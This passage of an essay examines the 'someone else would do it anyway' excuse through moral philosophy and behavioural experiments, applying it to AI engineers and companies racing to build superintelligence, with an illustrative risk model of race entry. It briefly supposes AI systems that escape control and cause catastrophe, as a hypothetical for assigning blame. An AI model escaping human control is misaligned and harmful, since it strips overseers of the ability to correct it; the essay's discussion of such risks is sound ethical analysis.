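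An engineer who is one of thousands at an AI company might also say that her own contribution is too small to matter. Glover treats this as a separate excuse. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates, which is too little for any villager to miss. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when small harms add up, each act counts as a fraction of the total and not as zero. But this doesn't answer the weapons scientist, because his country would get the same weapons if he stayed at home, whereas the village would keep a hundred beans if one bandit did.

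People often reply to such excuses by asking "what if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover objects that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If we describe it as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, things are no worse when everyone does it. A cruder description avoids this result but can lead to disaster. For example, a country that asked only what would happen if all countries disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

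Glover had more faith in side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, and a refusal on moral grounds might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. Each refusal can make the next more likely, which Glover calls a spiral. Taking a job while disapproving of it can also wear away a person's honesty and self-respect, and the philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2017) adds that someone with a weak character may go on to do worse things. But Glover admits that side effects won't settle every case, and they may even favour taking the job if the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work.

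### What would the excuse prove?

Politicians use the same excuse for selling arms. Glover mentions British sales to South Africa, which was then under apartheid. In July 2002 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, said that Britain could close its defence industry if it wanted to, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes the remark and attacks the reasoning. Blair left his listeners to work out what followed, and there are at least three possibilities:

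- Selling the arms is permissible, because it leaves nobody worse off.
- Selling them is wrong, but Britain deserves less blame than it would if its sales put more weapons into the world.
- Selling them is wrong, and stopping would not reduce the number of weapons.

Only the first would justify the sales. The second is a reason for leniency, and the third is only a reason not to expect much from a ban. People who say "someone else will" often switch between them. An AI researcher may begin by defending her job as harmless and, when challenged, say only that her resignation wouldn't help. A critic can agree that it wouldn't and still think she should resign.

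Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that a consequentialist compares what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted differently. If another country would have sold the same weapons to the same buyers, the comparison shows no harm. *Butterflies and Wheels* therefore misstates the theory when it argues that even consequentialism can't make the sales permissible because it condemns any act with a bad consequence.

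The website's argument about blame is better. It describes a hypothetical case in which three young men come across an old man alone. One of them is determined that somebody should rob the old man, and nobody can talk him out of it. If one of the others then commits the robbery, he is hardly blameless just because the old man would have lost his money anyway.

### George and the weapons laboratory

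In 1973 Bernard Williams published the best-known objection to consequentialist reasoning about such cases. He imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children, whose wife has to work to support the family. An older colleague offers to get George a well-paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George is against such weapons, but the colleague says that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably push the research faster.

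Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with people's well-being, would tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer was wrong and the reasoning behind it was worse. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so he has to build weapons because the other chemist is eager to. They treat his convictions as just one more set of preferences, to be set aside whenever other people's plans make that the best course. Williams argued that someone who lived like this would lose his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from what he believed in.

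George's case illustrates the worse-actor version of the argument because his rival would pursue the work with more zeal. It would test the no-difference version if the rival worked exactly as fast as George. Even then, a utilitarian would tell George to take the job if his family needed the salary more than the rival's family did.

Glover's reply to Williams is about another of Williams's examples, in which Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Glover says that if Jim refuses, he keeps his hands clean but other people suffer for it. He names this attitude after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover also doubts that Jim's revulsion is a reliable guide. He compares it to the guilt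 that an atheist who went to church as a child may feel for staying in bed on Sunday, which the atheist is right to ignore.

This reply is much weaker when a replacement would do the same thing. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. If George turns down the job and an equally productive man takes it, the weapons harm nobody who would otherwise have been safe, and only George's family is worse off. A consequentialist then can't accuse him of sacrificing the victims to his conscience. An AI engineer with several other offers would lose even less by refusing. The no-difference version answers one objection to taking the job, but the reason to take it has to be something else, such as the salary or the interest of the work.

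Fairness might be a reason to refuse a job in AI. Some researchers have given up good jobs in the field on principle, and whoever replaces them benefits from their restraint. Glover thinks it is unfair not to help push a car uphill, because the others have to push harder, but he sees nothing unfair in not voting, which makes nobody else's task harder. By the same reasoning, the replacement does not wrong the researchers who left. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, points out that people who care about fairness think an unfair act is bad whether or not it burdens anyone.

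### Two people shoot at once

In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Most people are confident that both acted wrongly, even though Parfit would still have died if only one of them had fired. If an act harms someone only when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, neither gunman harmed him. Anyone who judges each act only by its own effects must then conclude that neither did anything wrong, which is absurd.

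Parfit kept that definition of harm but changed the rule for when an act is wrong. He proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it is one of a group of acts that together harm someone. X and Y together killed their victim, so each acted wrongly.

Two AI companies could be in much the same position. Suppose both release systems that escape control, and either system alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. Each company can truthfully say that the other's system would have done the damage anyway. On Parfit's proposal, this excuses neither company.

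The proposal fits George less well. Both gunmen fire, but the chemist who would have taken George's job does nothing, so it is hard to see how he and George together harm anyone. If we count only George's act, we are back to judging him by the difference he makes, which is none. The proposal therefore works better against companies that are all building AI than against an employee with a replacement waiting.

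### Which group?

Parfit also had to say who belongs to the group. He would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently, but he would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire had no part in the killing. Parfit therefore defined the group as the smallest one for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently.

The rule correctly clears some people who cause a death. Suppose X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves a stranger's life by doing something that also kills Parfit, immediately and painlessly. If X hadn't used the poison, Y would have left Parfit alone, so the smallest group is just X.

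Other cases have more than one smallest group. Suppose that three companies build dangerous systems and that any two of the systems are enough to cause a catastrophe. If any two companies had held back, the catastrophe wouldn't have happened, so there are three smallest groups, each with two members. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue where four people are enough to lift some trapped miners to safety but five turn up, and he accepted that his rule needed an addition.

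The rule can also lead us to blame too few people. Suppose that X and Y could have got their guns only from one dealer. If the dealer had refused to sell, Parfit would have lived, so the dealer alone is the smallest group, and the rule, taken literally, leaves out both gunmen. Likewise, if every frontier developer depended on chips from one supplier, the rule would lead us to blame only the supplier for the catastrophe, and not the companies that built the systems.

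Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft he never published, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what groups do. He still thought that X and Y together act wrongly, but he no longer thought it followed that either of them acts wrongly, if we judge each act by all the facts. He treated blame as a separate question, which depends on what each of them had reason to believe and was trying to do.

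He then considered several versions of the shooting. If neither man knows about the other, each has every reason to think he is committing murder. Each deserves as much blame as a successful murderer, because the other gunman's presence is luck and doesn't make his own character any better. An AI company would be in the same position if it learned only after a disaster that a rival had been about to release the same system. It couldn't use the rival as an excuse, because it didn't know about the rival when it made its decision.

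If the gunmen agree beforehand to shoot, each does wrong when he agrees, because his promise makes the other more likely to fire. At that stage the death isn't certain, so each can still make a difference. This version of the case may be the most relevant to AI, although the companies never made such an agreement. Developers who announced that they would build superintelligence whatever happened, or founded new companies to compete with the old ones, made it more likely that others would carry on. If nobody can now stop the race alone, those earlier actions may be partly to blame.

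In the last version the men have no agreement, but each knows that the other will shoot, as members of a firing squad do. Parfit thinks that if they would lose nothing by holding fire, and there is the slightest chance that enough of the others will also hold fire, each should hold fire. If there is no such chance, he asks why they shot. They may have been following orders, or trying to spare one another the burden of being the one who killed. Depending on the details, they may deserve blame for their motives even though no single shot changed anything.

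### A small chance, or none

Kagan also wants to condemn acts like these without appealing to groups, by calculating each act's chance of making a difference. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens from a factory farm each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect the order. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more chicken suffers. The same calculation works for any threshold. If a group's acts together do more harm than good, and each has an equal chance of triggering the harm, the expected harm of each act is greater than its expected benefit.

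Resignations could work the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has to postpone its next model by a month for every 20 researchers who leave. A researcher who has no idea how many colleagues are leaving has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a month's delay, so the expected delay from her resignation is about a day and a half. She can't dismiss resigning just because it will probably change nothing.

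But the calculation only works if she is uncertain. Kagan imagines a phone call from the Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove to a customer that the shop will sell exactly 66 chickens that day without him. His would be the 67th, and the butcher will order the same number either way, so his chance of making a difference is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist can't then condemn the purchase, unless it has some other effect, such as encouraging other people to eat chicken. Similarly, if she is certain that someone would replace her, she has no chance of preventing the catastrophe by refusing, so its severity adds nothing to the expected value of refusing.

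Kagan thought such cases were rare. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, disagrees and returns to the arms trade. A rich warlord buys guns for child soldiers. The number he buys depends on his strategy and how many children he can find, but hardly on the price. If one dealer refuses to supply him, the price may rise slightly, but he buys the same number from the others. In oil-market terms, his demand has zero elasticity and leakage is 100%. Each dealer can know this, and on Kagan's view each does nothing wrong by selling.

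### What would each do if the other stopped?

The philosopher Felix Pinkert looks for the fault in what people would have done if others had behaved better. In his main example, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and another 100 people live by fishing downstream. Both factories release waste into the river, and either one's waste is enough to kill all the fish. If only one owner switches to a clean process, that factory can't compete and closes, and the fish still die. If both switch, both factories and the fish survive. The table shows how many people keep their livelihoods.

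| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

This is a Stag Hunt in which both players want the best result for everyone. Suppose each owner would go on polluting even if the other stopped, and both know this. If Ann switched, 100 workers would lose their jobs and the fishing community would gain nothing. So she acts rightly by polluting, and so does Ben, although together they have ruined 100 people for no good reason. Pinkert thinks that when people who know all the facts do this, there must be something morally wrong with at least one of them.

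Pinkert rejects the idea that Ann should do whatever would be best if everyone did it, because she would then have to put 100 people out of work for nothing. He instead adds a second requirement to doing what is best in the actual situation: a person should also be someone who would do what was best if others acted differently. Ann fails this test, because she would have carried on polluting even if Ben had stopped. Ben fails it too, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would do no good only because the other would carry on regardless. Pinkert regards this as a defect of character, because someone who cared about the workers and the fishing community would be ready to act differently as soon as that would help them.

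The test can be applied to two AI companies, X and Y, that each defend building superintelligence by saying the other would build it anyway. Suppose that only these two can build it, that the world would be best off if both stopped, and that if only one stopped, its staff would lose their jobs and no one would be safer. Suppose also that each can see what the other does and has time to respond.

| How the companies would respond | Whose excuse is true? | Verdict |
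|---|---|---|
| Each would stop if the other did | Neither's | Both act wrongly by building, because either could end the race |
| X would stop if Y did, but Y would build regardless | X's | X has done nothing wrong; Y acts wrongly, because X would have followed its example |
| Each would build regardless | Both | Neither acts wrongly by building, but both are at fault for being unwilling to stop |

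In the last row, both excuses are true and are valid defences of what the companies do, but neither company can claim to be taking part reluctantly. Only a company like X in the middle row (Firm L in the earlier example) can use the excuse with a clear conscience.

Pinkert proves that when a group of any size produces a needlessly bad result, at least one member is at fault under his two requirements, provided the members know what the others are doing and would still know if the others acted differently. Suppose one of three companies refuses to stop until both of the others have. If its stopping would have persuaded the last one to follow, its refusal is itself a fault.

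The proof doesn't cover people who have to choose at the same time. If Ann can't find out what Ben does until it's too late to respond, she has to act on her best guess. With the figures in the table, she should produce cleanly only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ben will. If she wrongly but reasonably thinks he won't, nobody is at fault for the result, but she may be at fault if she didn't try to find out. The plea for less blame is therefore stronger from someone who tried. A chief executive who had asked a rival about a joint pause, received a firm refusal and carried on would have a much better excuse than one who had simply assumed the answer.

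If a company is willing to stop but keeps this to itself, its rivals have no reason to think their own restraint would achieve anything. Pinkert therefore suggests, without fully defending the idea, that people should also make their willingness known. His arms dealer could sign a contract not to supply the warlord, which would take effect once enough other dealers had signed the same one. She could also just stop selling. The warlord would still get his guns, but the other dealers would learn that she was willing to join a boycott. Pinkert concedes that such a signal may lead to job losses, and that it is hard to justify if she knows nobody else is interested.

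### Taking part

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a difference that the individual makes. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their part changes the result. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. Hardly any of them could have made the firestorm noticeably smaller by staying on the ground. On Kutz's view, each is still accountable for the destruction of the city because each set out to do his share of it.

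This explains George's reluctance better than Parfit's rule did. It doesn't matter that his replacement has done nothing, since George would be joining the laboratory and working towards its goals. The same goes for an engineer who trains models for a company that she thinks is endangering the world. The other applicants don't excuse her any more than the reserve crews excuse a bomber pilot.

Rival companies are less clearly complicit in each other's actions. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to beat each other, and neither means to contribute to a joint project. Kutz's account of complicity requires a shared undertaking, and he treats harm from people who have no common purpose, such as drivers who pollute the same air, as a harder problem. Complicity therefore applies most clearly to employees, investors and suppliers who knowingly help a particular company. Pinkert's test is more useful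 for competitors.

Showing that a person is complicit also doesn't settle how much she is accountable for, or whether other considerations could outweigh her complicity. A safety researcher at an AI company helps it run and may make its products easier to sell, but she joined to make them less dangerous. She takes part in the enterprise as a whole without sharing all its aims. Even if she is accountable for some of what the company does, it doesn't follow that she should leave.

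### Did she cause it, and did she care?

Recent work on causation gives another reason to doubt that having a replacement removes a person's responsibility. Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg, writing in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2023), imagine that Suzy throws a stone through an elderly couple's window to upset them. Billy has the same idea and would have thrown a stone a moment later if Suzy hadn't. The window would have broken anyway, but Suzy broke it and is to blame for it.

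Gunnemyr and Touborg think a cause must meet two conditions. First, a continuous chain of events must lead from the cause to the effect, as one does from Suzy's spite to the stone in her hand and then to the broken glass. No such chain starts with Billy, who walked away. Second, the cause must make a difference, either to whether the effect happens or to how easily things could have turned out otherwise. Because Suzy was ready to throw as well as Billy, two people rather than one would have had to behave better for the window to survive.

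They contrast this with a case in which Suzy stands at a railway switch as a trolley approaches. She wants it to kill five people tied to the track, and she sends it left because she thinks they are there. In fact the two branches rejoin before they reach the five, who would have died whichever way the trolley went. Suzy's intentions are terrible, but she only changed the trolley's route and didn't cause the deaths.

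If a developer's system causes a disaster, the developer is like the person who threw the stone, and its rivals are like Billy. A developer who thinks superintelligence is inevitable may compare itself to Suzy at the switch instead, but she contributes nothing to the trolley's motion, whereas a developer hires the researchers, buys the chips and trains the system. The switch is a better comparison for a manager who decides which of two data centres will run a training job that is going ahead anyway.

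According to Gunnemyr and Touborg, a person is to blame for a harm only if they were a cause of it and it came about because they cared too little about it. Suppose the broken window gives the husband a fatal heart attack. If Suzy wanted to annoy the couple but cared as she should about whether they lived, she is to blame for the window but not for his death. AI developers could not easily use this defence after a catastrophe, because many have said publicly how likely they think one is. They have considered the worst outcome, so their blame would depend on whether they gave it enough weight.

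On this account, two engineers who do the same work and give the same excuse can deserve different amounts of blame. One has good evidence that an equally able person would replace her, has looked for ways to make the work safer, and would leave if leaving would slow the work down. She has helped to cause whatever follows, but she may care about it as much as anyone could ask. The other may also be right that someone would replace her, but that isn't her reason for doing the work, because she would keep the job even if it would otherwise stay empty.

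## Do people behave worse when they think they are replaceable?

Economists have tested whether this excuse changes behavior by offering people money to do something harmful, both when others might do it anyway and when no one else could. In most of these experiments, people behaved worse when they thought refusing would change little or nothing. The effect ranges from undetectable to an almost complete loss of restraint, and a clear social norm against the act may prevent the effect.

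### Eight people and eight mice

In an experiment in Bonn, 124 people, mostly students, each decided whether a healthy young mouse would live. They could take €10 and have the mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live on in a comfortable cage. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Nobody knew what the others were choosing, and if even one person in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died.

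Economists call a person pivotal if the outcome depends on what that person does. Someone deciding alone is always pivotal, while a member of a group of eight is pivotal only if the other seven all refuse the money. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports that 46.0% of people took the money when deciding alone and 58.6% did so in groups. If groups made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

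Every mouse in the group condition died, but the change in people's behaviour explains very little of that. If group members had behaved exactly like people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.7%. Because one person accepting was enough, more than 99% of the mice would have died even if nobody had used the excuse that someone else would do it. In an AI race where one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, the excuse would likewise explain very little of the risk.

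Falk and colleagues explain the change in behaviour with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that I am pivotal, and let c be how much the deaths of the mice matter to me, in units of €10. If I take the money, I get 1 − c. If I refuse, the mice still die with probability 1 − p, so I get −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good when

c ≤ 1/p.

Someone who minds the deaths as much as losing €40 has a c of 4. She would refuse the money if deciding alone, but in a group she would take it if she thought her chance of being pivotal was 25% or less.

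Most participants seem to have reasoned roughly this way. They took the money more often when they thought it less likely that the other seven had all refused. Still, 17.9% of those who were sure they couldn't save the mice refused. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. Nobody faced that choice, and the figure depends on an assumption about how concern for mice varies between people. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the people who took the money in groups would have spared the mice had they thought they could.

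### The first person to do it

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity, and 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if all eight gave up their €10, and 58.3% of participants kept theirs. The difference was larger than with the mice and much less likely to be due to chance.

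Participants then faced the same choice again, which they hadn't expected. People deciding alone behaved almost exactly as before. Group members had by then learned that someone in their group had destroyed the donation, and the share of them who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points.

In a third version, the eight people chose in turn, and each knew what the earlier ones had done. About 95% kept their €10 once somebody had destroyed the donation, compared with about 32% while it was still intact. The people who went first kept the money 43% of the time, which is not significantly more than people deciding alone. Falk and colleagues suggest that some hoped to set an example, or didn't want the blame for being first. Of the 30 first movers, 17 gave up the money, but only two of those donations survived. In the second round, 77% of first movers kept the money.

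These experiments test the excuse of an engineer who says "it's happening anyway" better than that of one who expects the next applicant to get her job. Each member of a group could take €10 whatever the others did, so nobody filled a place that someone else had left.

### Can a social norm stop people from using the excuse?

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the second form, which they call the replacement excuse. Participants could take a selfish action, and in some situations another participant could take it if they declined. The 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reports that people were more inclined to take the action when someone else could otherwise do so, but only if no social norm marked it as immoral.

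In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) conclude more cautiously that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. Their caution makes sense, because finding no effect doesn't show that the norm prevented one. An action that people condemn may also differ in other ways from one they tolerate, and a small effect can go undetected.

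The idea would explain why hardly anyone accepts the excuse from Glover's hired killer. A norm might have this effect because people who regard an act as forbidden never ask what would happen if they refused. Or they might ask, but still refuse because of what others would think.

Either way, the result matters for AI, where many people regard a job at a frontier company as admirable and others as reckless. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, this lack of a settled norm will make it especially tempting for people to excuse themselves by saying that someone else would do the work. That would strengthen Glover's point that refusing a job can make the work less respectable even when someone else takes it.

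### Markets where nobody can stop the trade

The best-known experiment on morals in markets is poor evidence about replaceability. In 2013 Falk and Szech reported that 45.9% of people would let a mouse die for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9% would do so in a market where buyers and sellers bargained over the money. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and got the same main result. But Falk and Szech had compared people who decided once, alone, with people who traded repeatedly. When Bartling and colleagues had both groups decide repeatedly, the difference disappeared, and they concluded that repetition, not the market, had caused the original difference.

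The excuse was also mostly false in that market. Each person could make only one trade, so for any pair about to make a deal, at least one of them could have reduced the number of deaths by refusing. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, therefore built markets in which it was true. Every trade earned the traders money and cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The markets differed in how much each person could trade:

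| Market | Could one person's refusal reduce total trade? | Share who tried to trade for a tiny gain at a comparatively large cost to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| One unit each | yes | 16% |
| Three units each, in a market three times as large | yes | 32% |
| Each person could supply the whole market | no | 83% |

In the last market, people traded as much as they would have if they hadn't cared about the vaccines at all.

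A few unscrupulous traders could have produced that total, since nothing limited how much they sold. To check, Ziegler and colleagues ran the same market with people whose earlier choices had shown moderate concern for the charity, and told them that the others were like them. Restraint disappeared just as completely. In another version, they showed participants selected results from earlier sessions, which led some to expect more trading by others. Those participants traded more themselves. This is better evidence than the correlation in the mouse experiment, where people who wanted the money might have convinced themselves that they were powerless.

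These traders had a social norm against the trades but made them anyway. In a separate question, 841 of 1,022 participants called it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself when €1.50 could go to UNICEF. Participants also rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they seem to have still thought the trades were wrong while making them. That is hard to reconcile with Bartling and Özdemir's working paper, unless the strength of the norm matters. Most people disapprove of keeping a euro that could have gone to charity, but few would be outraged by it.

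### Is it enough to hear the excuse?

In those markets, people really were replaceable. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann 2026) describes an experiment, run with Alexander Danzer, in which only the wording changed. They asked 2,408 people, chosen to represent Germany's adult population, to make three imaginary purchases: an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt, apples from New Zealand or Germany, and a flight or a train journey. The more polluting option was always cheaper. One participant in five had a choice carried out for real. Those who had picked the ordinary shirt received the €3 it saved, and those who had picked the organic one triggered a donation that cut carbon dioxide emissions. No other shopper could affect that donation, so the excuse of being replaceable didn't apply to the real stakes.

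Some participants read that if they didn't buy the polluting product, "someone else might". Compared with people who read nothing, they were 7.2 percentage points more likely to choose the ordinary shirt and 6.7 points more likely to choose the flight, with no significant change for the apples. A third group read only neutral facts, such as that other customers could also buy the shirts. The excuse didn't raise polluting choices significantly more than these facts did, so the experiment doesn't show that stating the excuse has any effect beyond that of the facts.

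A different excuse, that the product might go to waste if participants didn't buy it, worked better. People who read this excuse chose the polluting option 8 to 12 points more often than those who read nothing, and significantly more often than those who read the facts. They also thought that more of the other participants would choose it, although the product would go to waste only if other people didn't buy it. Holzmann and Danzer see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people arrive at the beliefs that suit them. A more innocent explanation is that people often assume others choose as they do.

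In another of Holzmann's experiments, a second buyer really could replace the first, but people made little use of this as an excuse. Participants could buy up to two products, each of which earned them money and caused emissions. Some were the only buyer, and others knew that a second person could buy whatever they left. Total purchases rose when there was a second buyer, mainly because second buyers took what the first had left rather than because the first bought more. Participants thought it less appropriate to buy everything when someone else was waiting, perhaps because that left the other person with nothing. Being replaceable lowered people's willingness to accept a carbon price by about five points, but only when the revenue went to the state budget.

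People also sometimes ignore excuses that don't involve being replaceable. *Resisting moral wiggle room* (2014) reports on games in which one player could repay another's earlier behaviour. Giving that player an excuse not to repay did not change how often they repaid. People may find it harder to excuse themselves when they owe something to a particular person than when the victim is a stranger or a mouse.

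These participants were all students or members of the public, playing for small sums. An AI researcher has far more money at stake, but also far more reason to think about the consequences, so the percentages can't be applied to AI companies.

### Can a convenient belief be true?

In the charity experiment where groups of eight chose at the same time, the excuse that someone else would take the money anyway was correct. Every group had at least two people who kept the money, so no one could have saved the donation by giving it up alone. Some participants no doubt wanted the €10 and were glad of a reason to take it, but that doesn't make the reason false. Rejecting a claim because of why people believe it is called the genetic fallacy.

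Even if someone else would have done the same thing, that doesn't settle whether the act was excusable. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

The psychology affects how far to trust someone who uses the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a rival would replace a certain company. The company will claim this 90% of the time if it is true and, because the claim is so convenient, 60% of the time if it is false. Hearing the claim should then raise a listener's estimate only from 50% to 60%. If the company made the claim only 10% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to 90%.

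A developer can apply the same discount to her certainty that someone else would build the AI, if she would probably feel certain whether or not that were true. She doesn't have to discount the evidence itself, such as the size of a rival's stock of chips, which doesn't depend on her hopes. But she should ask whether she has looked as hard for evidence that no one else would build it.

Falk and colleagues asked 87 people who had no part in the charity experiment to estimate how likely a group member was to be pivotal, and paid them for accuracy. Their answers were much the same as the participants', so the participants' beliefs probably weren't self-serving. Both groups far overestimated the chance, which was about 0.2%. A researcher who resigns to slow her company down may also be overestimating her influence. An AI company could run a similar check by asking outsiders with no stake in the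 company how soon a rival would match its next model, and comparing their answers with those of its own staff. If the staff consistently expected rivals to catch up sooner than the outsiders did, and sooner than rivals actually did, the company would have good reason to doubt its own use of the argument.

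## Should a careful developer race to keep out a worse one?

In the worse-actor version of the argument, which Anthropic uses in its policy on catastrophic risk, the danger from a company's rivals is a reason for it to build. This may be a good reason, but only if the company is right about its own conduct as well as its rivals' plans.

### Captain Responsible and Captain Reckless

Ethicists call the general form of this problem the moral problem of worse actors. Suppose an act would normally be wrong, but I can foresee that if I don't do it, somebody else will, and they will cause much more harm. How much wrong may I do to prevent that greater harm?

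Captain Responsible commands a unit that is ordered to raid a distant village. He thinks the order is a mistake, because the village poses no grave threat and the raid would probably kill civilians. But if he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead the raid instead, and hundreds of people will die rather than a handful.

Someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever the results will tell the captain to refuse, and a strict consequentialist will tell him to go. Both views seem implausible in more extreme cases. If Williams's chemist George knew that the man who would otherwise get his job would invent a weapon that killed hundreds of millions of people, it would be strange to say that this had no bearing on what George should do. Now suppose the captain is ordered to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers, and that if he refuses, his deputy will massacre them and also break somebody's finger.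 A strict consequentialist has to say that the captain must lead the massacre to prevent the broken finger.

A more moderate view gives weight to both the wrong and the harm it would prevent. As the difference between the two outcomes grows, the act becomes permissible and eventually perhaps obligatory. But it stays objectionable because the villagers, unlike an attacker hit in self-defence, have not given up their claim not to be harmed. The captain therefore owes them something even if he was right to go.

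On this view he should act reluctantly and rarely, say openly that the raid is wrong, and do as little damage as he can. He should also push for rules that would stop both him and Reckless, and help compensate the victims. An oil company that stays in one country with a murderous government and does all this may be acting with integrity. But a company that signs contracts with one such government after another, saying each time that some unnamed competitor would be worse, is using the argument as an excuse.

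The oil example has a real counterpart. Around 2000 the Canadian company Talisman owned part of an oil venture in Sudan, and revenue from the venture helped the government fight a civil war. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its share to an Indian company that was less open to such pressure. The Canadian government, which had regularly raised human rights with Sudan, lost influence there.

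An AI company that accepted the captain's duties would say how dangerous it thinks its own work is, and would ask governments to stop everyone, itself included. Amodei has done the first at length. *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, notes that he has also set out what AI legislation should contain and described steps that Anthropic has taken alone. But he calls a pause undesirable. The duty to compensate is harder to meet, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

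Many people would add that some acts can never be a duty, however bad the alternative. If building a very dangerous technology is one of them, the worse-actor version could at most make it permissible, so an engineer could accept the whole argument and still refuse to take part.

The AI race also differs from the captain's case. Reckless stays in camp if Responsible leads the raid, but careless companies will keep building superintelligence even if a careful one is building it too, unless the careful one gets there first and can then stop them.

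### What does entering the race achieve?

Suppose, with invented figures, that catastrophe has a probability of 15% if the careful company is the first to build superintelligence and 30% if another company is. If the careful company joins the race, it has a chance s of being first. Its entry also speeds up the race, which adds d to the risk for everyone, whoever wins. If it stays out, the risk is 30%. If it enters, the risk is

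0.15s + 0.30(1 − s) + d = 0.30 − 0.15s + d.

So entry lowers the total risk only if

d < 0.15s.

The careful company would halve the danger, from 30% to 15%, only if it were certain to be first. If it has a one in three chance of being first, its entry lowers the danger by an average of 5 percentage points, so joining the race makes things worse if it adds more than 5 points to the risk.

| Chance of being first | Most that entry may add to the risk if the company is 15 points safer than its rivals | The same limit if it is 5 points safer |
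|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| One in three | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |

Nobody has measured d. A new competitor attracts investment, trains people who later work elsewhere, and gives its rivals products to match, as Anthropic's Mythos did for Chinese companies. It may also reduce the danger by publishing safety research, lobbying for regulation or setting standards that others copy. If these benefits outweigh the extra haste, d is negative, and entering helps even if the company never wins. But this doesn't justify trying to be first, and the company might do most of this good from slightly behind the frontier.

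The result also depends on which rivals the company displaces. Suppose it would compete with two companies that are equally likely to be first, one with a 20% risk of catastrophe and the other with 40%. The average is 30%, as before. If the newcomer's one-in-three chance of being first comes entirely at the expense of the more reckless company, it can add up to 8.3 points of risk before its entry raises the overall risk, but if that chance comes entirely at the expense of the more careful one, the limit is only 1.7 points. A company that recruits staff by promising to be safe may well draw most of them from its most careful rival.

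The calculation so far assumes that the first company to build a system keeps others out. Suppose instead that the careful company builds first but fails to keep others out, and a rival's system later adds an independent 30% risk. The chance that at least one of the two systems causes a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. If the careful company has a 70% chance of keeping others out after winning, and gives up if it loses, the limit on d falls from 5 points to about 2.5. If that chance is below about 41%, entry can't lower the risk even when d is zero. These figures would improve if the first system helped people defend themselves against the second.

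When a company already in the race decides whether to leave, the only haste that counts is what it would cause from now on, because leaving wouldn't undo the haste it has already caused. So even if founding Anthropic was a mistake, closing it now could also be a mistake. A company could also have been right to enter but be wrong to stay, if it was careful at first and competition has since made it less careful.

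### The case against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026 this question divided people who agree that AI might kill everyone. Scott Alexander started the dispute with a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a demand he thought was becoming the consensus among people worried about AI. As he describes it, SURA requires companies that understand the danger to stop building AI even if their rivals continue, their employees to resign even if they work on safety, and governments that understand the danger to restrict AI at home even if other countries race on.

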